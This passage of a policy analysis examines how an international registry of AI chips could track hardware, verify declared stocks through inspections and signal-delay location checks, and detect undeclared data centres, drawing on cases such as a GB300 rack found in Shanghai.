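A worldwide registry that recorded everything except these chips would have about 97% coverage, or between 92% and 99% across Epoch's interval. If they were in one place, 660,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 20 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Most of the resale orders that journalists have described were for hundreds or a few thousand chips, but the buyers of the largest alleged shipments are unknown.

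Whether export-controlled chips in China can be registered later depends on who runs the registry. Selling these chips is not illegal inside China, according to Epoch, so their owners have less to fear from a Chinese registry than from an American one. A registry that both countries joined could match Chinese entries with the makers' serial numbers, but the owners might then have to explain where they got the chips.

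### A server rack in Shanghai

In November 2026, journalists made a match of this kind from a loan document. unwire.hk's *Nvidia GB300 NVL72 據報現身上海 出口管制成效再受質疑* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings. Shanghai Shuoyao, a company, had pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. The rack is an Nvidia system about the size of a large refrigerator, with 72 Blackwell chips, and needs a US licence for export to China. According to the loan document, it was in a Shanghai data centre. The bank listed the rack's serial number in a filing to Chinese regulators, and the number matched a model assembled by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte in a public warranty database.

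Bloomberg published the story on 27 November. Three days later Gigabyte said it had traced the serial number to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Gigabyte did not name the customer. DIGITIMES's *GB300現身上海爆牽涉其中 技嘉喊冤「我們也是受害者」* (2026) reports that Gigabyte described the rack as a sample unit and said it had obtained US export permission before shipping it to Malaysia.

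The serial number connected a loan in Shanghai with a sale in Taiwan and let Gigabyte, at least, identify the last recorded buyer. With the serial number, investigators know whom to question. This is the main practical benefit of serial records, and it didn't require a worldwide registry.

The number does not show what happened between the two records. Gigabyte said it did not know how the rack got to Shanghai, and the loan papers don't show how it got there or whether anybody had a licence for the journey. Shanghai Shuoyao confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed sent the rack to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Because the number identifies only the rack, it can't prove on its own that all 72 original chips are still inside.

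Malaysia's records do not seem to have filled the gap. The country has required a permit to export such chips since July 2025, and the rack arrived there after that date. But The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* reports that the government admits it has no specific law to stop physical re-exports. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers, which suggests that his ministry has no full list.

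Journalists learned of the rack because its holder wanted to borrow money. An owner who pays in cash may leave no such document. The rack is also a tiny part of the problem, because it has the computing power of roughly 180 H100s and Epoch's median estimate equals about 3,700 such racks.

### Chips sold before registration began

If a registry includes only new chips, it omits every chip already sold. At the end of 2025, those chips amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents, far more than any estimate of smuggling. The unregistered share would shrink quickly if sales of computing power continued to grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a registry that recorded every new chip from January 2026 would cover about 62% of the world's stock by the end of that year and 85% by the end of 2027. The older chips could still do as much computation as before.

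An opening census could bring in most of this stock, but the rest would be harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that police and intelligence agencies search for existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. The proposed treaty would ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty's upper limit for training runs.

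A limit as low as 16 H100s would give good protection if it worked. But 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so searchers would be looking for holdings that many small companies and university departments could afford. Most of these owners would not be trying to hide anything and might not know about the rule.

Aarne and Petrie hope that owners would also return some older chips for refitting with the security processor they propose. They do not estimate how many.

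### Resold, retired and ownerless chips

A chip can also drop out of a registry after its owner has registered it correctly. The owner might sell it to a buyer who doesn't know about the duty to report, or put it in a storeroom and forget it. Epoch's worldwide total doesn't show how many chips are lost this way, because it counts both retired chips and those still in use. Ten thousand discarded A100s would have about enough computing power to complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in 90 days.

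Insolvency makes chips harder to track because the person who should file the report may no longer have a job. Suppose a cloud company with 5,000 H100s fails. A liquidator sells the chips in 50 lots to pay the creditors, and some of the buyers resell them. The registry still lists 5,000 chips under a company that no longer exists. An official could in principle trace each chip, but would have to follow at least 50 sales instead of asking one owner.

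Lenders could help here because they have a financial reason to keep track of hardware that secures their loans and, as the Shanghai loan shows, may have its serial numbers. A registry could require lenders to report defaults and liquidators to report each sale.

The IAEA's Code recommends that regulators attach conditions to licences for the safe management of disused sources, including, where applicable, agreements to return them to the supplier. A similar condition for chips would send old hardware back to a company that already has the sales record. Owners would probably want payment, since used chips can be resold, whereas getting rid of a used radioactive source usually costs money. Registering chips of this kind later looks fairly realistic if the regulator acts while the last holder still has the paperwork.

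### Consumer graphics cards

Gaming cards fall outside the usual definition of an AI chip, so they count in neither the numerator nor the denominator of coverage. But Aarne and Petrie describe Nvidia's leading gaming cards as not dramatically less powerful for AI than its leading data-centre chips, and arguably better value.

They still think regulators can leave these cards out. They doubt enough exist for anyone to stockpile many, and expect that a buyer who tried would become easier to spot with every purchase. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would probably notice if a government or large company used them at scale. They also think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a model that is very powerful for its time across large numbers of home computers. As a precaution, a regulator could ask distributors to show that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers.

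Aarne and Petrie make a good case for not registering every gamer, but they are less convincing on quantities. They use consumer cards as the yardstick for how much data-centre compute a registry may miss, without giving a figure for the stock of consumer cards, so a regulator could not tell whether a registry met that standard.

Unregistered consumer cards would give malicious users enough computing power to adapt or run a model, but not to train a leading one. If that turned out to be dangerous, registering the cards later would help little, because recalling them from millions of homes would probably be impractical. One proposed way to make future consumer chips less useful in clusters is a small tax on fast networking or general-purpose capability.

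### Chips made outside the reporting countries

When a company makes, sells and installs its chips in a country that has not joined the registry, officials elsewhere may have no record of them, whereas a diverted Nvidia chip still appears in Nvidia's sales. At present this mainly concerns China, and Huawei in particular. Outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips, and converting them into H100-equivalents would add uncertainty.

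Much of this compute could enter the registry at once if China joined, because Huawei presumably knows what it has sold. Without China, better American records would not help register it. Scher and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to lead their treaty together and to verify each other's compliance independently.

However, membership might not be permanent. Aarne and Petrie point out that no technical mechanism could stop a country with its own chip industry from making chips that break the agreed rules. Inspectors would therefore visit registered chip factories at random to check for undeclared chip production.

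### Military and classified holdings

Existing registers give little guidance on military chips because they mostly exclude military programmes. The IAEA's Code does not apply to radioactive sources in military or defence programmes. It also lets a country withhold information about civil sources if sharing it would jeopardise the country's security. The EU's AI Act and energy register have defence exemptions too.

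None of the counts of AI chips described above lists military holdings separately, but the world total does include chips that armed forces buy from commercial makers. If Nvidia's sales records showed 100,000 more chips delivered to a country than its civilian owners declared, the gap could be due to military purchases, smuggling or careless record-keeping. The government could clarify this by declaring how many chips its armed forces hold in total, without saying where they are, although other countries could not easily check the number.

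A registry could also keep some entries confidential. The American system for radioactive sources includes Department of Energy facilities, and only people with a need to know can see the entries. That works within one country, where the government already has the right to the information. Between rivals, each side would have to trust an international body with a list of the other's most sensitive computers, or accept that the list leaves them out. If a state-owned factory supplied a secret military site directly, the chips would appear in neither the registry nor any published sales figures.

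## How can a declared stock of chips be checked?

An owner can keep declaring chips it no longer has. For example, a company that has smuggled 500 H100s into China has a good reason to keep listing them at its data centre in Malaysia, because removing them would invite questions. To catch this, an inspector has to confirm that the listed chips exist and are where the owner says. The inspector can visit the site or test a chip's location over a network.

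### Counting a random sample

Counting every chip in a large data centre is slow, but a random sample is often enough. If a share f of the chips on a list is absent, each randomly chosen chip is present with probability 1 − f. All n chosen chips are present with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the inspector finds at least one gap with probability:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks give:

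1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The length of the list hardly affects this result, so 300 checks work about as well on a list of 2 million chips as on one of 20,000. For 95% confidence, the inspector needs roughly 3 ÷ f checks. But a regulator usually cares about the number of missing chips rather than the percentage, and a given number is a smaller share of a longer list, so finding them takes more checks. The table assumes that 3,200 chips are missing, which is the number of H100s that could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and treats every listed chip as an H100.

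| Chips on the list | Share that 3,200 missing chips make up | Random checks for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 32% | 8 |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 93 |
| 1 million | 0.32% | 935 |
| 20.2 million (world, end of 2025) | 0.016% | about 18,900 |

Even the last row requires checking fewer than one chip in a thousand.

The formula assumes that each pick is independent. Choosing one Nvidia rack and counting all 72 chips in it is closer to one check than to 72, because a thief would probably take the whole rack. The owner also must not learn the picks early enough to bring in chips from elsewhere. Inspectors should visit all of an owner's sites on the same day, or the owner could show them the same chips twice.

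A chip may be missing because its owner forgot to record a repair or sale, so its absence doesn't prove cheating. If 3 of 300 sampled chips are missing, the true share of missing chips is probably between 0.2% and 3%, and the inspector has to find out what happened to each of the 3.

Checking a sample of listed chips tests whether the list is correct, not whether it is complete, however large the sample. If Nvidia had listed all 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported and 50,000 of them had gone missing, seven random checks would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one missing chip. But if those 50,000 had never been listed, no number of these checks would have found them. Inspectors can partly make up for this by also picking chips from the racks and looking them up in the registry, though this finds unlisted chips only in the buildings they visit.

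### Inspections by the US government

The US already sends officers abroad to check on exported goods, including AI chips. Mondaq's *BIS End-Use Checks* describes two kinds of visit. In a pre-license check, an officer checks before export whether the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, an officer checks whether the buyer has used or passed on the goods lawfully. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can carry out a post-shipment verification even if the shipment needed no license.

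BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Only 54 took place before shipment. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks, or some 1,600. The total averages about seven checks per working day across all controlled American exports, including AI chips.

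If an officer could examine ten randomly chosen chips per visit, the worldwide sample of 18,900 would take 1,890 visits, slightly more than BIS made for all goods that year. In practice it would take fewer, since many of the chosen chips would be in the same large data centres, but most of those centres are in the United States, where BIS does not make end-use checks.

BIS's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would add 40 export control officers abroad and nearly 290 enforcement agents, and would fund 1,077 positions in total, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) puts the requested increase in enforcement staff at 370 positions, which may include specialists as well as agents. Congress will decide whether to approve the request. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that investigators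 had more cases and leads than they could handle.

#### Copied labels and blocked visits

The embassy or the host government sends the company a letter that identifies the transactions in question. This advance notice lets a dishonest owner prepare and know which hardware to show. Liberal.gr's *Nvidia* relays a report from late 2024 that Nvidia had asked the server makers Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. A person close to Supermicro said that smugglers who expected a check copied the serial numbers of the servers they had bought and attached them to other servers. Five smugglers told the news site The Information that Supermicro's recent checks had not caught them.

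The sources are anonymous, and smugglers may exaggerate their cleverness. Still, a printed label is easy to copy, so an inspector should read each chip's identity electronically.

Owners can also refuse a visit. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot complete a check, it can put the company on its Unverified List, after which exporters can no longer use licence exceptions to supply it. If a host government is blocking the check and it is still incomplete after 60 days, BIS starts proceedings to add the company to the Entity List, a much harsher blacklist. In its remote-access rule, BIS also threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion of the rule.

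Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that some inspections of shipments had also been blocked at Megaspeed, after which Nvidia's top lawyer put the company on a no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Earlier in 2026, Huang had said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's Nvidia chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports. The two statements are compatible if Nvidia got access later, but the blocked inspections make the count harder to accept without seeing it. Huang also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating. The US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie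 v datovém centru v Šanghaji*.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do. An agreement could also make the refusal itself a breach, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the site contained.

### Following a chip from factory to scrap

An inspector's count is valid only for the day of the visit. To rely on it for longer, inspectors need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held each chip, with physical evidence that nobody has swapped or removed it. In the process Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors first locate the chips, by visiting owners or monitoring the factories, and then keep the chips under watch.

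For a new chip, the chain of custody would start at the packaging plant, where an inspector records its serial number before the crate is sealed. At each handover, the recipient checks the seal and signs for the same serial numbers. These signed records also supply the entries for a material balance. In the data centre, inspectors put numbered seals on the racks and cameras at the doors. A technician has to break a seal to replace a faulty chip, so the repair should leave a record of both the old chip and the new one. The chain ends when a witness watches a recycler destroy the chip.

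Inspectors who find the seals and camera footage intact can skip most of the recount. But if a camera fails for a week, they have to count again, and they may find that chips are missing but be unable to tell where they went.

Today's supply chain has many such gaps. Gigabyte could trace the rack in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia but did not know how it got from there to China. At the Senate hearing, Huang conceded that people had smuggled computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

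Windows Central's *Nvidia's H20 AI GPUs in the spotlight* summarises a 2025 Reuters report that US officials had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers at high risk of diversion, to follow them in transit. Most of the trackers were in the packaging, so they could help investigators follow a box to a warehouse, but not follow the servers after they were unpacked. Dell said it was not aware of the government initiative.

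Employees are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need little new technology, but warn that their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal those accomplices are. A chain of custody should help, because faking one requires the cooperation of drivers, warehouse staff and technicians as well as the owner.

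Scher and Thiergart think countries could begin physical inspections immediately if they had the political will to admit inspectors. They consider remote location checks less intrusive but technically less mature.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A remote check has to establish which chip is replying and how far away it is. A typical version works as follows:

1. At the factory, the maker stores a secret number, called a private key, inside the chip. It records a matching public key next to the chip's serial number.
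2. Later, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip uses its private key to compute a signature for that number and sends it back. Only someone with the private key can compute the signature, and an old one is useless because the random number is new each time.
4. The server tests the signature against the public key and stops the timer. Half the delay, multiplied by the speed of light, is the greatest possible distance to the chip.

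Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip delay. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 km. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

A cheat can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light. If a computer in Malaysia forwards the server's request to a smuggled chip in Shanghai and returns the chip's signature, the reply still arrives too late to have come from a chip in Malaysia. Delay is therefore better evidence of location than an internet address, which a user can easily disguise.

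#### How accurate is it?

The accuracy depends mostly on the network and on how close the server is. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. These delays make an honest chip seem possibly further away than it is. A chip 300 km from the server might take 10 milliseconds to reply, which would show only that it is within 1,500 km. A slow reply is therefore a reason to try a nearer server before making an accusation.

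An inspector with servers in several cities can draw a circle around each and find where the circles overlap. That may be enough to show that a chip is not in China. The method is much less useful for telling Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, or one data centre from its neighbour. For a site registry, inspectors would have to put a trusted server inside or very near each data centre. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds would place the chip within 15 km of the server, but signing alone could take the chip longer than 0.1 milliseconds.

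#### Stolen keys

Scher and Thiergart say the main security problem is protecting the private key. If a smuggler extracts the key from a chip, an ordinary computer in Malaysia can produce valid signatures while the chip runs in Shanghai. The delay will be consistent with Malaysia because the computer is there. The smuggler only has to keep the real chip from contacting the server.

Makers therefore have to design chips so that nobody can read out the key, even in a laboratory. Scher and Thiergart expect that this will require better security than chips had in 2024, especially against a government with money and expertise. Inspectors can reduce the risk by combining the two methods. They could test every chip remotely each day and visit a random sample of a few hundred, where they would have each chip sign a new random number while they stand next to it. A computer with a stolen key will pass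 the daily test, but an inspector who asks to see the chip will find it missing.

#### Older chips

Chips already in use may lack the necessary protection, and makers cannot add it to a finished chip. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting a second, secure processor next to such chips. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of this in less than two years and then fit it to existing hardware. The processor would have to be attached so firmly that an owner could not leave it in Malaysia and ship the chip to China. Scher and Thiergart mention enclosures that destroy the chip when they detect tampering, but owners may object to putting a $30,000 chip at that risk.

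### What Nvidia has deployed

The most widely reported system of this kind is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia privately demonstrated a location feature in 2025. An Nvidia official said the feature estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. In May 2026, Nvidia (2026) introduced Fleet Intelligence to customers as a way to monitor and optimise large groups of chips.

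The owner installs a small program, or agent, on its servers. The agent collects data on each chip's temperature, power, errors and use, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей* adds that the system can verify cryptographically that a chip is running approved firmware, the basic software built into it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the agent works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but can prove a chip's authenticity cryptographically only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia has sold millions of Hoppers, so a large part of the stock cannot be authenticated this way.

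On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that staff would continue to visit customers after delivery.

The 100,000 chips are a small share of the world stock, which is extrapolated to be roughly 42 million H100-equivalents in September 2026. They would make up 0.24% of it if all were H100s and about 0.6% if all were Blackwells. Megaspeed alone imported more chips than that. The number should grow as more neoclouds install the agent, but the new requirement does not cover American cloud companies, which own a far larger share of the stock.

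TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has also not given a timetable for the requirement or said exactly how audits will establish location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty. Before the announcement, Nvidia had reportedly required enrolment only from Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become official cloud partners, and it did not automatically receive location data from every user.

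In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted that the original voluntary version could do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to install it. A mandate removes that option for honest neoclouds, but a smuggler can still unplug the servers so that they stop reporting to Nvidia. Chips also stop reporting when they break or when an owner switches them off for maintenance. If 1% of 100,000 chips were not reporting at any time, someone would have to account for 1,000 of them. This is manageable, and a list of those chips would help inspectors decide where to go better than a purely random sample would.

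### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a mechanism for location tracking or inventory monitoring. Chipmakers would also have to share credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

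The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to keep it in the final text, according to unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill then, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the chip bill has a good chance of becoming law.

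Even with full compliance, the Act would not produce a global registry, because it concerns chips sent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. If that share stays the same, the Act could reach at most 28% of new compute, and less once Chinese-made chips are excluded. How well the Act could verify a declared stock also depends on what the Commerce Department accepts as "inventory monitoring". A signed reply to a nearby server would be fairly strong evidence, but a spreadsheet in which the owner confirms its own stock would add little to a declaration.

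#### Objections to compulsory tracking

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that chip tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. Nvidia has weakened this objection by requiring a tracking tool itself. Its experience with 100,000 chips suggests that collecting data at scale is feasible. That experience does not show that the system can withstand a determined cheat, because most owners who installed the agent voluntarily had no reason to attack it.

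Another objection is that a tracking feature could let in spies or saboteurs. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this and says it puts no secret tracking devices in its products. Jacobs reports that Nvidia's agent can observe chips but not disable them, and customers can inspect the published code. Security specialists cited by TRT World think chipmakers can build location verification without compromising the chip or the customer's confidentiality.

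These replies are convincing about the agent, whose code anyone can read, but less so about the rest of the system, because customers cannot inspect Nvidia's servers in the same way. The agent also sends data on how heavily an owner uses its chips, which a location check does not need and a competitor would want. A system built only for a registry could collect much less. Scher and Thiergart point out that remote checks can reveal just a chip's general location, without letting anyone into the building.

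For an international registry, agreeing on who runs the servers would be harder than agreeing on the amount of data. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust results from an American company's servers, but several governments could each run their own and compare the delays. Baker and colleagues also advise caution with any mechanism that can enforce rules as well as verify them. They suggest, for example, requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. This advice would apply to a chip that someone could switch off remotely.

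Separate servers would not remove the need to trust the chip itself. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into chips, and expect cheaters to be able to get around such features until research advances substantially. A government that suspects Nvidia of hiding something in its chips cannot easily rule this out by testing them, and the United States would have the same difficulty with a location check built into Huawei's chips.

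## Can undeclared data centres be found?

Serial-number counts and signal timing both start from a list of declared chips. To find a data centre whose chips are not on the list, an inspector has to look for the building, or for traces of the people, equipment and money that went into it. This works fairly well for large sites but becomes much less reliable below about 10 megawatts (MW), which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s.

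### Signs of a data centre

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove around the clock. Large sites use chillers (industrial refrigeration machines) and often cooling towers, which shed heat by evaporating water. Much of this equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes cooling equipment as a key reason large data centres are discoverable.

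Analysts can sometimes also tell whether a site is running. A satellite camera may record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks in the picture. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* cites such streaks on the cooling-tower fans as its evidence that one building of a Virginia data centre is operating. Epoch estimates the site's capacity at 82 MW and 88,000 H100-equivalents.

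Infrared cameras can detect the heat that data centres give off. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, calls them particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. Lagonsin (2026), in *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, describes a thermal satellite image that shows warm cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards at a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale. Bitcoin mines, like data centres, have halls full of processors that run day and night, so an analyst needs more than heat to tell them apart.

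A utility company can look for undeclared data centres in its electricity records, because a data centre's demand hardly changes between day and night, while most shops and offices use much less power at night. The same search will also pick out bitcoin mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and factories that run around the clock.

A large site usually leaves records before it opens. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, lists building permits, grid connection requests, job advertisements and water use among the signs visible in public data. Most of the databases it names belong to US agencies, so the search would be harder in a country that publishes less. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that even in the United States, state and local laws vary and some construction records are not public. Hardware purchases can also leave traces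 in customs data, suppliers' order books and bank records. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million, excluding the building.

Analysts normally need several of these sources at once, as Epoch AI does for its dataset of large sites. In an entry quoted by 404 Media, Epoch AI concludes that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips are running at one site. It bases this on turbines that appear to be connected, the lack of much construction around them, and a post by Elon Musk. The number presumably came from Musk, since pictures of turbines don't show how many chips a site has. The owner of an undeclared site would not publish that number.

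The choice of sources also depends on who is searching. Satellites can photograph a country without its permission. Aircraft take sharper pictures but need access to the country's airspace, and a search of electricity records needs the utility's cooperation. A government can arrange all three at home, but to check on a rival it has mainly satellites and spies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that US intelligence agencies use satellites, spies, intercepted communications and chip supply chain records to locate large quantities of foreign compute. As a nuclear precedent, the IAEA routinely uses satellite images to assess what countries have told it and to plan inspections.

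### Detection by size of site

Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of four sizes to see how small a site can be before these methods stop working. They assumed at first that nobody tries to hide the site. Their figures for ordinary buildings come from US government surveys. The building counts in the table are their percentages multiplied by the roughly 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States in 2018.

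| H100-equivalents | Steady power | Typical cooling | Data centres worldwide | Ordinary sites with a similar profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling-tower arrays or chiller plants | No separate estimate | Large bitcoin mines, smelters and other heavy industry |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 above this size | About 175,000 small and mid-size US buildings with a cooling tower, mostly much smaller ones |
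| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | About 180,000 US buildings with central chillers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 above this size | About 2.5 million US buildings with such units |

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is slightly larger than the one in Chester. Its power demand alone would not identify it, because cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power. US officials have found 137 mines that average 75 MW, and some reach 500 MW. But places that use this much power are probably rare enough for analysts to examine each one.

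A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, roughly the size of a supermarket, but its cooling equipment is far larger than an ordinary building of that size would need. Among US commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres, 43% have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. That 3% still amounts to about 175,000 buildings, so an analyst would look for tall arrays on the ground and ignore small rooftop units.

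A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad, like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. It uses about as much electricity as a mid-size business, and the United States has millions of those.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite, but that smaller sites are much harder to find. Aerial photographs are of limited help, because they show the same ordinary equipment in more detail than satellite images do. Sensors for vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country.

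Sites below 10 MW are large enough to matter, because about 3,200 H100s, which need a little over 3 MW, could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The problem will also grow as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing speed per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, two and a half years of progress would let a 10 MW site hold about 32,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000, while looking much the same from above. The site could then complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

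### The evidence for 10 MW

The 10 MW figure comes from a test that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 of a classifier, a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four misses are weak evidence that the classifier cannot find small sites, because one that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test cannot show where in that range detection starts to fail. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, which is an independent reason to expect detection to change at roughly this size.

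The perfect score above 10 MW is hard to judge because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites Clymer tested. If there were ten sites, a classifier that finds only 75% of large sites would have about a 6% chance of finding them all. With 50 sites, a perfect score would be fairly good evidence of a detection rate above 94%.

They do not report the false alarm rate either, which matters greatly in a search of a whole country. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand US commercial buildings, analysts would have 5,900 false leads. By comparison, the whole world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, although this is probably an undercount. Analysts could discard many false leads by checking electricity records, but only where the utility cooperates.

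Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis. They think it shows that analysts can detect data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents but does not establish the smallest detectable size. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those in published research.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated and very uncertain. Clymer's test does not reduce the uncertainty much, because a test sample can only include data centres that somebody has already identified.

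### Employees and other witnesses

People who have worked at a site, including builders, electricians, technicians, delivery drivers and AI researchers, can report it even if it can't be identified from above. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including whistleblowers, spies and interviews by international inspectors, as highly feasible and available within a year. They also suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or chipmaking, to confirm that none has joined a secret project. This would be very intrusive.

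Small sites have fewer witnesses. If each person who knows about a site has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18% with 10 such people and 98% with 200. These figures assume that people decide independently. In a secret government project they probably would not, since the government would choose loyal staff and could threaten all of them with the same punishment.

An owner who spreads one training run over many small sites needs more people in total. MIRI, a research institute that favours a halt to the most advanced AI development, considers a network with tens of thousands of locations in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. Technicians would have to visit each location for setup and maintenance, and MIRI argues that nobody could guarantee they would all stay silent. The argument is convincing at that scale, but less so for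 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Whistleblowers also need a safe way to reach an inspector, which their own government may not provide.

### Tracking chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors can count on finding a building with 5,000 H100s. Such a building needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and a government that already has the chips could probably hide it. They therefore think an international agreement should focus on tracking chips and not rely on finding secret data centres.

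They also argue that buildings are a poor match for what the agreement regulates. They cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than 20% of data centres' power. The share has probably risen since, but a list of all sites above 5 MW would still include many without AI chips. It would also include sites that run governments' classified networks, and governments might refuse to let foreign inspectors in just to confirm that those sites contain nothing the agreement regulates.

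Scher and Thiergart expect new chips to be easier to monitor because they come from a small number of factories. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips are made with versions of one manufacturing process at the Taiwanese company TSMC, which probably only two or three plants can run. They concede that China's own supply chain is an exception.

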